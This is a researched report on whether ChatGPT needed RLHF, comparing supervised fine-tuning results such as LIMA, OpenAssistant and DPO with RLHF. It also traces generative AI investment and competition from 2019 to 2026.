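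LIMA's main weakness was its handling of harmful requests. Only 13 of its training examples involved toxic or malicious prompts. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten where the user had bad intentions, and it was most likely to fail when those intentions were implied. Ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, and more examples of refusals would presumably have helped. Still, harmful answers would have been much easier to get from a public chatbot with that failure rate than from ChatGPT, whose users had to invent jailbreaks.

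LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though none of its 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved its conversations. Fedus and Schulman both credited conversational data with much of ChatGPT's advantage over earlier models. If 30 dialogues can supply a large part of that advantage, that part didn't depend on RLHF.

### Volunteers' conversations

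More than 13,500 volunteers created the data for OpenAssistant, an open project to build an alternative to ChatGPT. They wrote messages as both the user and the assistant, in 35 languages, and gave them 461,292 quality ratings. The Decoder reported that the assistants the project released in April 2023 had only supervised training. In the project's own test, people preferred the answers of its 12-billion-parameter model to those of ChatGPT's model 48.3% of the time, nearly a tie. heise online's *OpenAssistant* notes that the project's model may have done this well partly because it refused less often.

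Automatic tests gave less favorable results. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) compares several of the project's later models with ChatGPT. The Elo column gives a chess-style rating based on comparisons between answers, and the last two columns give scores out of 1.

| Model | Elo | OpenAI's test collection | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Supervised, Pythia 12B | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
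| Supervised, LLaMA 30B | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| RLHF, LLaMA 30B | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Supervised on top-ranked conversations, Falcon 40B | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The RLHF version of LLaMA led the supervised version by 89 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 63% ($1/(1+10^{-89/400})$). This is close to the 61% calculated from AlpacaFarm's results and well below InstructGPT's 73%. On the other two tests, RLHF made no difference or slightly hurt performance.

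OpenAssistant's models gained only a little from RLHF. *OpenAssistant Conversations* suggests this was partly because the volunteers had ranked one another's messages instead of the model's, which may have made the RLHF weaker than OpenAI's. The paper also says that many users found the RLHF models better at following instructions.

The Falcon model has a higher Elo rating than ChatGPT, which implies that it should win about 62% of the time. It was trained without reinforcement learning, though the project used the volunteers' rankings to choose its training conversations. But it could barely write code, which was one of ChatGPT's most popular uses. A supervised model could evidently give answers that looked as good as ChatGPT's while being far less useful. The gap in coding had more to do with the base model than with RLHF, since the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was no better at code with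 RLHF than without it.

### Following instructions with almost no training

Some later experiments used even less training than LIMA. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a prompt, the same for every request, that contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully written answers. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B did better than their fine-tuned versions, which in Llama 2's case had been trained with RLHF.

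With GPT-3, even a carefully chosen prompt had helped less than supervised training. The newer base models were stronger, but they may also have benefited from ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande and colleagues found many of these answers on the web by 2023, so a base model's training data could have included many examples of how an assistant talks. A GPT-3.5 base model that finished training in early 2022 could not have learned from ChatGPT.

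Fine-tuning seems to change a model less than one might expect. Researchers can measure the change by taking a fine-tuned model's answer and checking how highly the base model ranks each token, given the tokens before it. Most of the time, the base model ranks the same token first. The differences are mostly in words that set the style or begin a response, and once an answer has begun well, the base model would often continue it in much the same way.

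In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the usual training to find out which ones mattered. They used LIMA's examples and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and had a language model compare each resulting model's responses with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, correcting for response length. A model of equal quality would win 50% of the time.

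| Change to the base model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on the answers without the questions | 43.3% |
| Training only on poems, with their titles as prompts | 23.7% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |

The rules gradually made the model more likely to end its response, made it less likely to repeat itself, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The model usually gave a reasonable answer with these rules, although none of them is obviously related to following instructions.

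Llama 2 might have seen instruction data in pretraining, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the answers-only experiment on OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included any. OLMo trained this way won 43.7% of the time. Base models also gave a question's own answer a higher probability than another question's answer about as often as fine-tuned models did (80% of the time for the base Llama 2, compared with 77% for the fine-tuned version). So the base model can usually match an answer to its question, but it gives every answer of the right type too low a probability to produce one.

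These results make it very unlikely that RLHF was needed to produce an assistant that answers questions instead of continuing them, but they don't show that such an assistant would be good. The opponent was a small model trained on about a thousand examples, and a model that beats it a quarter of the time could still be far worse than ChatGPT.

### Are preferences still useful when the examples are good?

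Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, directly compared better examples with added preference data. Many developers of open models were fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5, then training on the stronger GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers. They found that this second stage helped a lot. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the gain came from GPT-4 being better than GPT-3.5, rather than from preferences being better than examples.

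Researchers trained three versions of several base models using a fixed set of instructions. They trained the first version on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions, and the second on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of them and GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. They trained the third on GPT-4's answers, without preferences. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

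For most of the base models, training on GPT-4's preferences as well as GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. These findings are surprising because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the test, which should have favored the models trained on preferences.

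Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simple simulation, in which 100 possible answers are ranked from worst to best. A teacher's answers are typically around the 80th percentile, and a student's around the 40th. If the student imitates the teacher, its answers also end up near the 80th percentile. If it instead learns which of its own answers a judge prefers, comparing them in pairs, it improves but stays well below the teacher, because it produces almost no very good answers for the judge to reward.

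Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that OpenAI could have skipped RLHF by using better demonstrations. GPT-4 writes a long, careful answer as readily as it compares two answers, but a contractor with hundreds of prompts to get through may not, and may not know enough to write one. In 2022 there was also no GPT-4 to imitate, except inside OpenAI towards the end of the year.

### What people can judge but not write

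The simplest argument for learning from preferences is that most people can tell which of two poems is better, though few could write either. Good evidence supports it. Judges preferred replies from Anthropic's RLHF assistant and summaries from OpenAI's small RLHF model to ones written by people. A model that only imitated those writers would have had trouble writing better than they did.

LIMA avoided the problem by using existing answers from the web, where experts have written a great deal and votes had already identified some of the best writing. But this works only for requests that people answer in public. Few people post a polite reply to a confused customer, or the fourth draft of a cover letter after a reader has rejected the first three.

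Preference data also includes negative examples. Goldberg (2023), a researcher on language processing, argues that a student who learns only from demonstrations can keep a wrong idea if no demonstration contradicts it. For example, if every demonstration uses a numbered list, a model may learn to always write one, even in a letter of condolence. If the model writes such a letter and a labeller ranks it last, training on that ranking discourages lists in such letters.

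This argument has less direct evidence. The improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is consistent with it, since PPO, unlike FeedME, can learn from bad answers, but extra data and longer answers could also explain the improvement. Sharma and colleagues' results count against the argument, since their preference data included rejected answers yet added almost nothing to good demonstrations.

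Goldberg thought another argument mattered more. Schulman had argued in a talk that imitation can teach a model to make things up, as OpenAI also said in its post about ChatGPT. Goldberg added that this is a problem only for requests that depend on the model's own knowledge. A model can find everything it needs for a summary in the text it is given, and a story doesn't have to be true.

He also applied the argument to models trained to imitate ChatGPT. LLaMA and GPT-3.5 contain different information, so training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT teaches it to assert things it hasn't learned and to decline questions it could have answered. The imitation models' lower scores on Natural Questions fit this prediction, although Gudibande and colleagues attributed them to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the test.

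*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned models on several instruction datasets and had experts and GPT-4 judge the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, made the models invent more facts. Wrong details in the answers often came from training examples on similar subjects.

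But Ghosh and colleagues also found that a technique called LoRA avoided much of the damage without reinforcement learning. LoRA, published in 2021, trains only a small number of added parameters. Models trained this way learned how to begin a response and drew the rest from what they had learned in pretraining. Llama 2 gave better answers after LoRA training on 1,000 examples than after full fine-tuning on 326,000.

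Goldberg's claim that developers "must use RL" to get truthful answers is therefore too strong. He admits that in reinforcement learning, labellers cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never does, so it needs some supervised examples first and may then say it too often. Still, the case for training on preferences is strongest for truthfulness. Nearly all of InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA came from RLHF, even if the automatic grader exaggerated the gain.

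### Using preferences without reinforcement learning

A developer can use preference data without PPO. The simplest alternative is rejection sampling, which uses a reward model to choose among several candidate answers, much as Google did with LaMDA. If the reward model always picks correctly, the best of four answers is on average at the 80th percentile of the language model's usual output, and the best of 16 is at the 94th. The developer can show the chosen answer to the user, or fine-tune the language model on it and repeat the process. The fine-tuning method is much like FeedME with an automatic rater.

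OpenAI had used rejection sampling successfully a year before ChatGPT. Its best WebGPT model, from December 2021, was trained on human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and used a reward model to choose among its candidate answers. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes the reward model as well. It starts from the same goal as PPO, which is to get a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from the supervised model $\pi^{SFT}$. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

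$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's probability rises or falls according to its reward, $\beta$ controls how strongly, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Both have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the language model being trained, $\pi_\phi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

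$$L_{DPO}(\phi) = -E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss for any pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the clear Moon answer twice as probable as before and the jargon-heavy one half as probable. The expression in the large brackets becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The language model learns from both answers but generates no text during training. DPO therefore takes less compute than PPO and is easier to get working.

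Because these alternatives exist, lacking PPO would probably have hurt OpenAI much less than lacking preference data. DPO wasn't available in 2022, but rejection sampling and FeedME were, and OpenAI had used both. Goldberg's arguments are also mostly about preferences. He counts any method with an external scorer as reinforcement learning, a much broader definition than most researchers use.

### Could imitation have worked in 2022?

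Christiano's view that imitation would have worked nearly as well is most convincing for single requests judged by ordinary people. With good examples, supervised models matched or beat models trained on preferences in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, and LIMA beat text-davinci-003. The RLHF model won 73% of the time against a model trained on the sort of examples OpenAI had collected, and RLHF won a little over 60% of the time in the two experiments with more supervised data. At a 60% win rate, users would have preferred the supervised answer two times out of five, and few people would notice the difference without seeing the answers side by side.

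His view is less convincing for truthfulness and for harmful requests. LIMA failed on four of ten malicious prompts, and Anthropic found that reinforcement learning made a model considerably less harmful than supervised revision alone. Both results suggest that a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have caused OpenAI more trouble. Nearly all of these comparisons used single requests, so very long conversations remain almost untested.

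OpenAI had what it needed to build a good supervised assistant in 2022. GPT-3.5 finished training early that year, and the forum posts that LIMA used were already on the web. Even if each handwritten answer took an hour, one person could have written 1,000 in about six months, and OpenAI had already employed about 40 labellers. Anthropic had also shown in 2021 that a few sample conversations could make a base model act as a helpful assistant, so OpenAI didn't need an RLHF model to supply the style.

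It is less clear that OpenAI would have known to do this. Zhou and colleagues published their result in May 2023, when researchers had seen what a good chatbot's answers looked like and wanted a cheap way to get them. In 2022 it was natural to assume that a better assistant needed more demonstrations, and OpenAI's were mostly short. But without RLHF, its researchers would have had a strong reason to find out why their supervised models were disappointing. Longer answers are not difficult to try, and they had most of a year to do so between finishing GPT-3.5 and launching ChatGPT.

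## Generative AI investment before November 2022

Investors were funding generative AI (models that produce text, images or computer code) well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Microsoft had been negotiating a new investment in OpenAI since that summer. Neither ChatGPT nor its use of RLHF can have caused investment that was coming anyway, so measuring ChatGPT's effect on the boom requires an estimate of what investors would have spent in 2023 without it.

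### Funding from 2019 to 2022

The most widely quoted totals come from Stanford HAI's annual AI survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that they cover private investment in AI start-ups that had received more than $1.5 million. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) uses data from the same source and notes that it excludes publicly traded companies and companies' own spending on research, wages and infrastructure. Keywords and industry tags determine which start-ups count as generative AI, so the totals include some mistakes.

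Private investment in AI peaked at $132 billion in 2021 and fell to about $103 billion in 2022. Generative AI accounted for about $0.84 billion in 2019, less than $5 billion in 2021 and about $2.85 billion in 2022, when it made up less than 3% of AI investment. (The 2019 figure and the $103 billion are calculated from later totals and published growth rates.) Venture funding for companies of all kinds fell by about 35% in 2022, according to the data firm Crunchbase, as interest rates rose. Investment in AI start-ups fell less, by 22%.

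The generative AI series apparently leaves out Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, since that deal alone exceeds the series' total for the entire industry that year. The series also couldn't have included Microsoft's next $2 billion when it was committed in 2021, because the companies kept it secret until January 2023. But New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the largest investments behind Stanford's total for 2023. Some of the jump between 2022 and 2023 may therefore come from counting Microsoft's money in 2023 but not in earlier years.

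### Products that sold without RLHF

In June 2022 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, began selling Copilot for $10 a month. Copilot suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types. It ran on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on computer code without RLHF. Base models tend to continue the text they are given, which makes them poor assistants but suits a programmer halfway through writing a function. Microsoft said 400,000 people subscribed in the first month, which would bring in $48 million a year if they all paid full price.

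The image generators reached a wider public. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney opened its generator to everyone in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August. Such models are trained on captioned pictures, usually to turn random noise into a picture that fits the caption. Anyone can write a caption, so users didn't need the skill that GPT-3 required. Midjourney's founder said in August that the company was already profitable. More than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2 by late September, when OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

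As far as their makers have disclosed, none of these image generators used RLHF. Human taste did influence Stable Diffusion, because its developers chose many of the training images with a model that predicted how attractive people would find them. FeedME similarly used human ratings to select training text.

Jasper, a start-up that sold software for writing marketing copy, solved GPT-3's prompting problem with templates. A customer filled in a few boxes about a product, and Jasper turned the answers into a prompt for OpenAI's API. Jasper expected about $75 million in revenue in 2022. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes documents in which OpenAI expected less than half as much, just under $30 million, and expenses of about $545 million. Until late November, the models OpenAI offered Jasper had at most FeedME training, so Jasper's sales didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

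### The 2022 funding rounds

| Company | Month in 2022 | Amount | Valuation | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | $580 million | Not announced | None |
| Adept | April | $65 million | Not announced | None |
| Inflection | May | $225 million | Not announced | None |
| Stability AI | October | $101 million | About $1 billion | Stable Diffusion |
| Jasper | October | $125 million | $1.5 billion | Marketing software |

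These five rounds add up to about $1.1 billion, or 38% of Stanford's total for the year. Over 90% of the money in the table went to companies working mainly on language models or on software agents built from them. Only Stability AI's $101 million went to a company known for images, although image generators were the focus of public attention in 2022 before ChatGPT. Most of the money went to companies that had no product to sell.

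Anthropic is the only one of the five known to have been training its own models with RLHF at the time. It raised its $580 million in the same month it published its paper on the RLHF assistant. The existing trend is therefore a baseline for a world without ChatGPT, but only a rough one for a world without RLHF.

About $500 million of Anthropic's funding, more than a sixth of all generative AI investment in 2022, came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder's other businesses. That source of funding ended when FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

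Established venture firms were becoming interested too. In September, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital published the essay *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, which credited GPT-3 as a co-author. They wrote that the technology could "generate trillions of dollars of economic value", a line Kahn quotes. Sequoia had a financial interest in this prediction, having bought OpenAI shares in 2021. Still, the following month Stability AI and Jasper announced their funding rounds within a day of each other, both at valuations of around $1 billion or more. Most start-ups were struggling to raise money that year.

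### Microsoft's talks with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI largely because it was afraid of falling behind Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal (Fortune, 2024). Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches (GeekWire).

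RLHF can't have played much part in that decision, because OpenAI had not yet published its first results with RLHF on language models. By the second investment, in March 2021, OpenAI had published its summarization work, but customers were using a version of GPT-3 trained without reinforcement learning. According to FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al* (2026), a court order in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion from the first $1 billion it invested and up to $12 billion from the next $2 billion.

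Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft* reproduces some of Microsoft's internal emails, which the same lawsuit made public. On 28 April 2022, Sam Altman sent Nadella a plan for reaching artificial general intelligence and a proposal for a new deal. Nadella told colleagues the same day that he was happy to keep paying for OpenAI's hardware and running costs, but wanted full rights to the technology in return. Microsoft had funded about 90% of those costs until then. "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft," he wrote, referring to how IBM had let Microsoft keep control of the software for IBM's personal computers. GeekWire connects this email with the later $10 billion investment, but Nadella didn't mention a sum in it.

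By 13 July he was alarmed at the cost. One of Microsoft's accounts, presumably the one for its AI business, was going to show a loss of $4 billion the next year, and he had seen nothing like it in 30 years in the industry. But he also wrote "I want to spend this money", as long as Microsoft developed its own chips and expertise alongside OpenAI's. He testified in 2026 that backing OpenAI had been a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Microsoft had given up some of its own research to supply OpenAI, so stopping would have been expensive.

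According to GeekWire, the talks that led to the $10 billion investment began that summer. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott required that revenue to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

OpenAI was on course to reach less than a third of that target. ChatGPT may have saved the deal if Microsoft meant the target as a strict condition, but it seems more likely that Microsoft was flexible, or that Altman exaggerated how strict the condition was to motivate his staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) summarises press reports that the two companies were in "advanced talks" by 20 October, and by then OpenAI must have known that it would fall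 far short. Microsoft had also seen OpenAI's next-generation model over the summer, and probably learned more about OpenAI's prospects from it than from a year of API sales.

The October reports gave no amount. In January, Reuters' *Microsoft in talks to invest $10 billion in ChatGPT-owner OpenAI* (2023) relayed a report that documents sent to prospective investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the round. ChatGPT came out only a month before that date, so the companies had probably settled much of the deal before the chatbot's success was clear.

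ChatGPT may still have raised the price. The January talks valued OpenAI at $29 billion, up from about $14 billion in the 2021 share sale according to Kahn, or nearly $20 billion according to the reports that SiliconANGLE cites. Even so, Microsoft would probably have invested several billion dollars in early 2023 without ChatGPT, and could plausibly have invested the full $10 billion.

### Large companies' own spending

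Figures for start-up funding leave out most of what Google and Meta spent on AI. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 6,144 of Google's own chips. The company also planned to spend about $9.5 billion that year on offices and data centres in the United States, though not all of that was for AI. In January Meta had announced a research supercomputer planned to have 16,000 graphics processors, the chips most companies use to train neural networks.

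On 26 October 2022, Meta forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 and said that AI accounted for nearly all of the planned growth. It wanted the hardware mainly for recommending videos and choosing advertisements. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. Investors had other complaints, including Meta's spending on virtual reality, but they were not yet rewarding a company for announcing plans to buy more AI hardware.

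Nvidia makes most of those processors. Its data-centre revenue rose from $3.0 billion in the financial year to January 2020 to $6.7 billion the next year, partly because it had bought another company, Mellanox, and to $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022. Growth then almost stopped. Revenue was $3.75 billion in the quarter to April 2022, $3.81 billion in the next and $3.83 billion in the quarter to October. New American limits on exports to China probably explain some of the slowdown, but any rush by start-ups and laboratories to train generative models in the autumn of 2022 hardly showed in Nvidia's sales.

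### A boom already under way?

People who think ChatGPT only accelerated an existing boom can cite the autumn funding rounds, Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, and the popularity of earlier products. In October 2022, The Information's *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft* already described OpenAI's text and image generators as "a mainstream hit". Copilot and Jasper had paying customers, and neither depended on demand for a chatbot.

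The main counterargument is that revenue was small. Copilot's first subscribers, Jasper and OpenAI's API together brought in perhaps $150 million a year, even counting twice the money Jasper passed on to OpenAI, compared with $2.85 billion of investment in a single year. Image generation was also a difficult business because Stability AI gave its best product away. Jasper depended on OpenAI, which could start serving Jasper's customers directly. Interest rates were rising and FTX had collapsed, so a year of disappointing sales could have ended the enthusiasm of autumn 2022, as happened with many other technologies that venture firms had recently favored.

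The first view seems right about the large investors, and the second about nearly everyone else. Microsoft committed to OpenAI because of its rivalry with Google and what it had seen of OpenAI's models, and slow sales of image generators would not have changed either reason. A general rush by smaller investors was much less certain.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Generative AI funding grew from $0.84 billion in 2019 to $2.85 billion in 2022, a factor of about 3.4, or about 50% a year. Another year of growth at that rate would have brought it to $4.3 billion in 2023. Other assumptions give quite different estimates for 2023.

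| Assumption | Generative AI funding in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Funding was $4 billion in 2021 (an invented figure) and keeps falling at the same rate | $2.0 billion |
| It rises by the average yearly amount since 2019 | $3.5 billion |
| It rises at the average yearly rate since 2019 | $4.3 billion |
| It doubles | $5.7 billion |
| It rises at the average rate, and Microsoft also invests $10 billion | $14.3 billion |

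The first row is included because funding could have been falling just before ChatGPT. Gilbert + Tobin say only that the 2021 total was less than $5 billion, which doesn't rule out a fall in 2022 along with the rest of the venture market.

The estimated size of the surge depends far more on whether Microsoft's investment is counted than on the choice of growth rate. Stanford's total for 2023 was $25.2 billion. The Association of American Universities (AAU) puts this at nearly nine times the 2022 figure and attributes it to a "ChatGPT effect". Against a baseline of $4.3 billion, the surge was about $21 billion, or about $11 billion if Microsoft would have invested its $10 billion anyway.

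Even the figure in the last row could be too low for a world without ChatGPT, because it assumes that nothing else in 2023, such as the release of GPT-4, would have excited investors.

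## Investment and competition after ChatGPT

Three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Over the next five months, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies launched chatbots, and Nvidia forecast a jump in sales that surprised Wall Street. Some of these companies had already been planning much of what they did before ChatGPT came out.

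### Google's code red

Google reacted to ChatGPT more openly than any other company. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), citing the Times, says Google feared that people would use chatbots instead of its search engine. Hemmadi's *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (2022) adds that employees had raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting. In December, Google asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. They attended several meetings about speeding up the company's AI work, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

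CNBC also reported the company-wide meeting, but only the Times reported the rest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in March 2023 that he hadn't issued a code red himself, though others at the company might have used the phrase. He has never denied that ChatGPT changed Google's plans.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. In the announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't mention ChatGPT and described Bard as a product of Google's long work on LaMDA. A Google advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Google gave the first members of the public access to Bard on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

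*Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying in a 2025 interview that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He may have meant a few months after ChatGPT, which is about when Bard came out, or a few months after Bard. Either way, he was suggesting a short delay. But he had a reason to make it sound short, since a long delay would mean that Google had badly misjudged the technology. Jeff Dean's admission that Google hadn't appreciated what people would use chatbots for suggests a longer delay.

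### Microsoft's investment and the new Bing

Microsoft confirmed its investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, five days after announcing 10,000 job cuts. It called the deal the third phase of a partnership that began in 2019 and listed ChatGPT as one of three products built on its computers, after GitHub Copilot and DALL-E 2. It didn't disclose the sum, which the press reported as $10 billion. *Advent of AI* (Samdup, Pannell and colleagues, 2023), a law firm's note to clients, puts the total OpenAI had raised from Microsoft and others by that month at around $11.3 billion, which probably includes earlier funding. The two companies had been negotiating since the summer of 2022, so ChatGPT at most raised the price or removed some last doubts.

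ChatGPT had more influence on the new Bing, at least on its timing. Microsoft had seen OpenAI's next model that summer and begun planning a search product around it. But it launched the product ten weeks after ChatGPT, against OpenAI's advice to slow down. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the launch as the start of a race and told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Microsoft hasn't published its earlier schedule, so nobody outside the company can say how much earlier the launch came because of ChatGPT.

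### Meta and the Chinese companies

Meta had begun to rethink its AI hardware before ChatGPT. Reuters later reported on an internal memo from September 2022 that said the company had fallen behind in the tools and computers it needed to develop AI. In February 2023, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, without mentioning ChatGPT. Meta released its LLaMA models to approved researchers on 24 February. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) recounts that somebody leaked them a week later and that Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

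Meta, by contrast, spent less on buildings and equipment in 2023 than it had planned before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022 it expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion. It lowered that forecast several times after ChatGPT's release and spent about $28 billion, partly because it had switched to a cheaper data centre design. ChatGPT probably still influenced which products Meta built that year.

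In China, the search company Baidu confirmed on 7 February that it was building a chatbot, Ernie Bot, and presented it on 16 March. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, admitted that it was imperfect and said he was presenting it then because customers wanted it. Alibaba and SenseTime followed in April. These companies were responding to the demand ChatGPT had revealed, not to a loss of Chinese users, since OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. Baidu had been training language models since 2019 and had one with 260 billion parameters by the end of 2021. It named RLHF among Ernie Bot's training methods, which suggests that a company with a large model could add RLHF within months once it had a reason to.

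### Nvidia's forecast

On 24 May 2023, Nvidia forecast sales of $11 billion for the quarter to July, while analysts had expected about $7 billion. Its shares rose 24% the next day. Sales for the quarter reached $13.5 billion. Data centres accounted for $10.3 billion of that, up from $3.8 billion in the last full quarter before ChatGPT.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named ChatGPT as a cause of the new demand for the company's chips. In February he told investors that the previous two or three months had dramatically changed his view of the year, and in May he said that the "ChatGPT moment" had helped companies see how to turn a language model into a product. Nvidia had designed the chips and started making them long before demand rose, so it could meet some of that demand quickly.

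The orders were real, though Huang stood to gain from describing demand as a historic turning point. Nvidia's data-centre sales had been flat for three quarters before ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to argue that they were about to triple anyway.

### The money, 2022 to 2026

Amounts are in billions of dollars. The four companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia's financial years end in January, so its figure for 2022 covers the year to January 2023.

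| | Generative AI start-up funding | Capital spending, four companies | Nvidia data-centre revenue | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.9 | 151 | 15.0 | under 0.03 | almost none |
| 2023 | 25.2 | 148 | 47.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 33.9 | 228 | 115 | 6 | 1 |
| 2025 | – | 410 | 194 | over 20 | 9 |
| 2026 | – | 725 (planned) | 89 (May–July only) | nearly 70 (September) | over 65 (July) |
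| Kind of figure | Estimated | Added up from company accounts; 2026 is a forecast | Audited to January 2026, then company-reported | Company statements; 2022 is a forecast and 2026 a press report | Company statements; 2026 is a press report |

The start-up column uses Stanford HAI's estimates up to 2024. Stanford revised the series after first publishing the 2023 figure, and the growth rate it gave for 2024 implies about $28.6 billion for 2023. From 2023 on, the revenue columns show annualised revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than its revenue over the past 12 months. The 2026 figures are the least certain, because Axios relied on unnamed sources for OpenAI and Reuters on a single source for Anthropic.

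A few very large deals determine start-up funding totals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) attributes about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide to such deals. One decision by Microsoft or Amazon can therefore look like a change in the whole market. In September 2023, for instance, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than all generative AI start-ups had raised in 2022.

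The capital spending column shows no rise in the year after ChatGPT. Microsoft spent about $10 billion more in 2023 than in 2022, but Amazon built fewer warehouses and Meta cut back. Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled over roughly the same period, so these companies evidently moved money from buildings and ordinary servers to AI chips before they increased their total spending. Hiring was also slow to respond. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* covers an AI hiring index whose median across 27 countries was −4.32 in 2023 and turned positive only in 2024, at 6.80. The paper questions how well such indices measure AI activity, but the timing matches the four companies' spending. Their total spending began to boom more than a year after ChatGPT came out, when other products and models were also encouraging investment.

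### Comparing with the earlier trend

Start-up funding in 2023 was an estimated $11 billion to $21 billion above its earlier trend. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also exceeded its trend. It grew 58% in the year to January 2022 and 41% the next year. Another 41% would have brought it to about $21 billion in the year to January 2024, but it reached $47.5 billion, about $26 billion more.

Projections of the funding trend from before ChatGPT become less reliable the further they extend. If funding for generative AI start-ups had grown by 25% a year after 2022, it would have reached about $4.5 billion in 2024, and if it had doubled every year, about $11 billion. By 2026, it would have reached $7 billion at the lower growth rate and $46 billion at the higher one. The data from before ChatGPT do not show which rate is closer to the truth.

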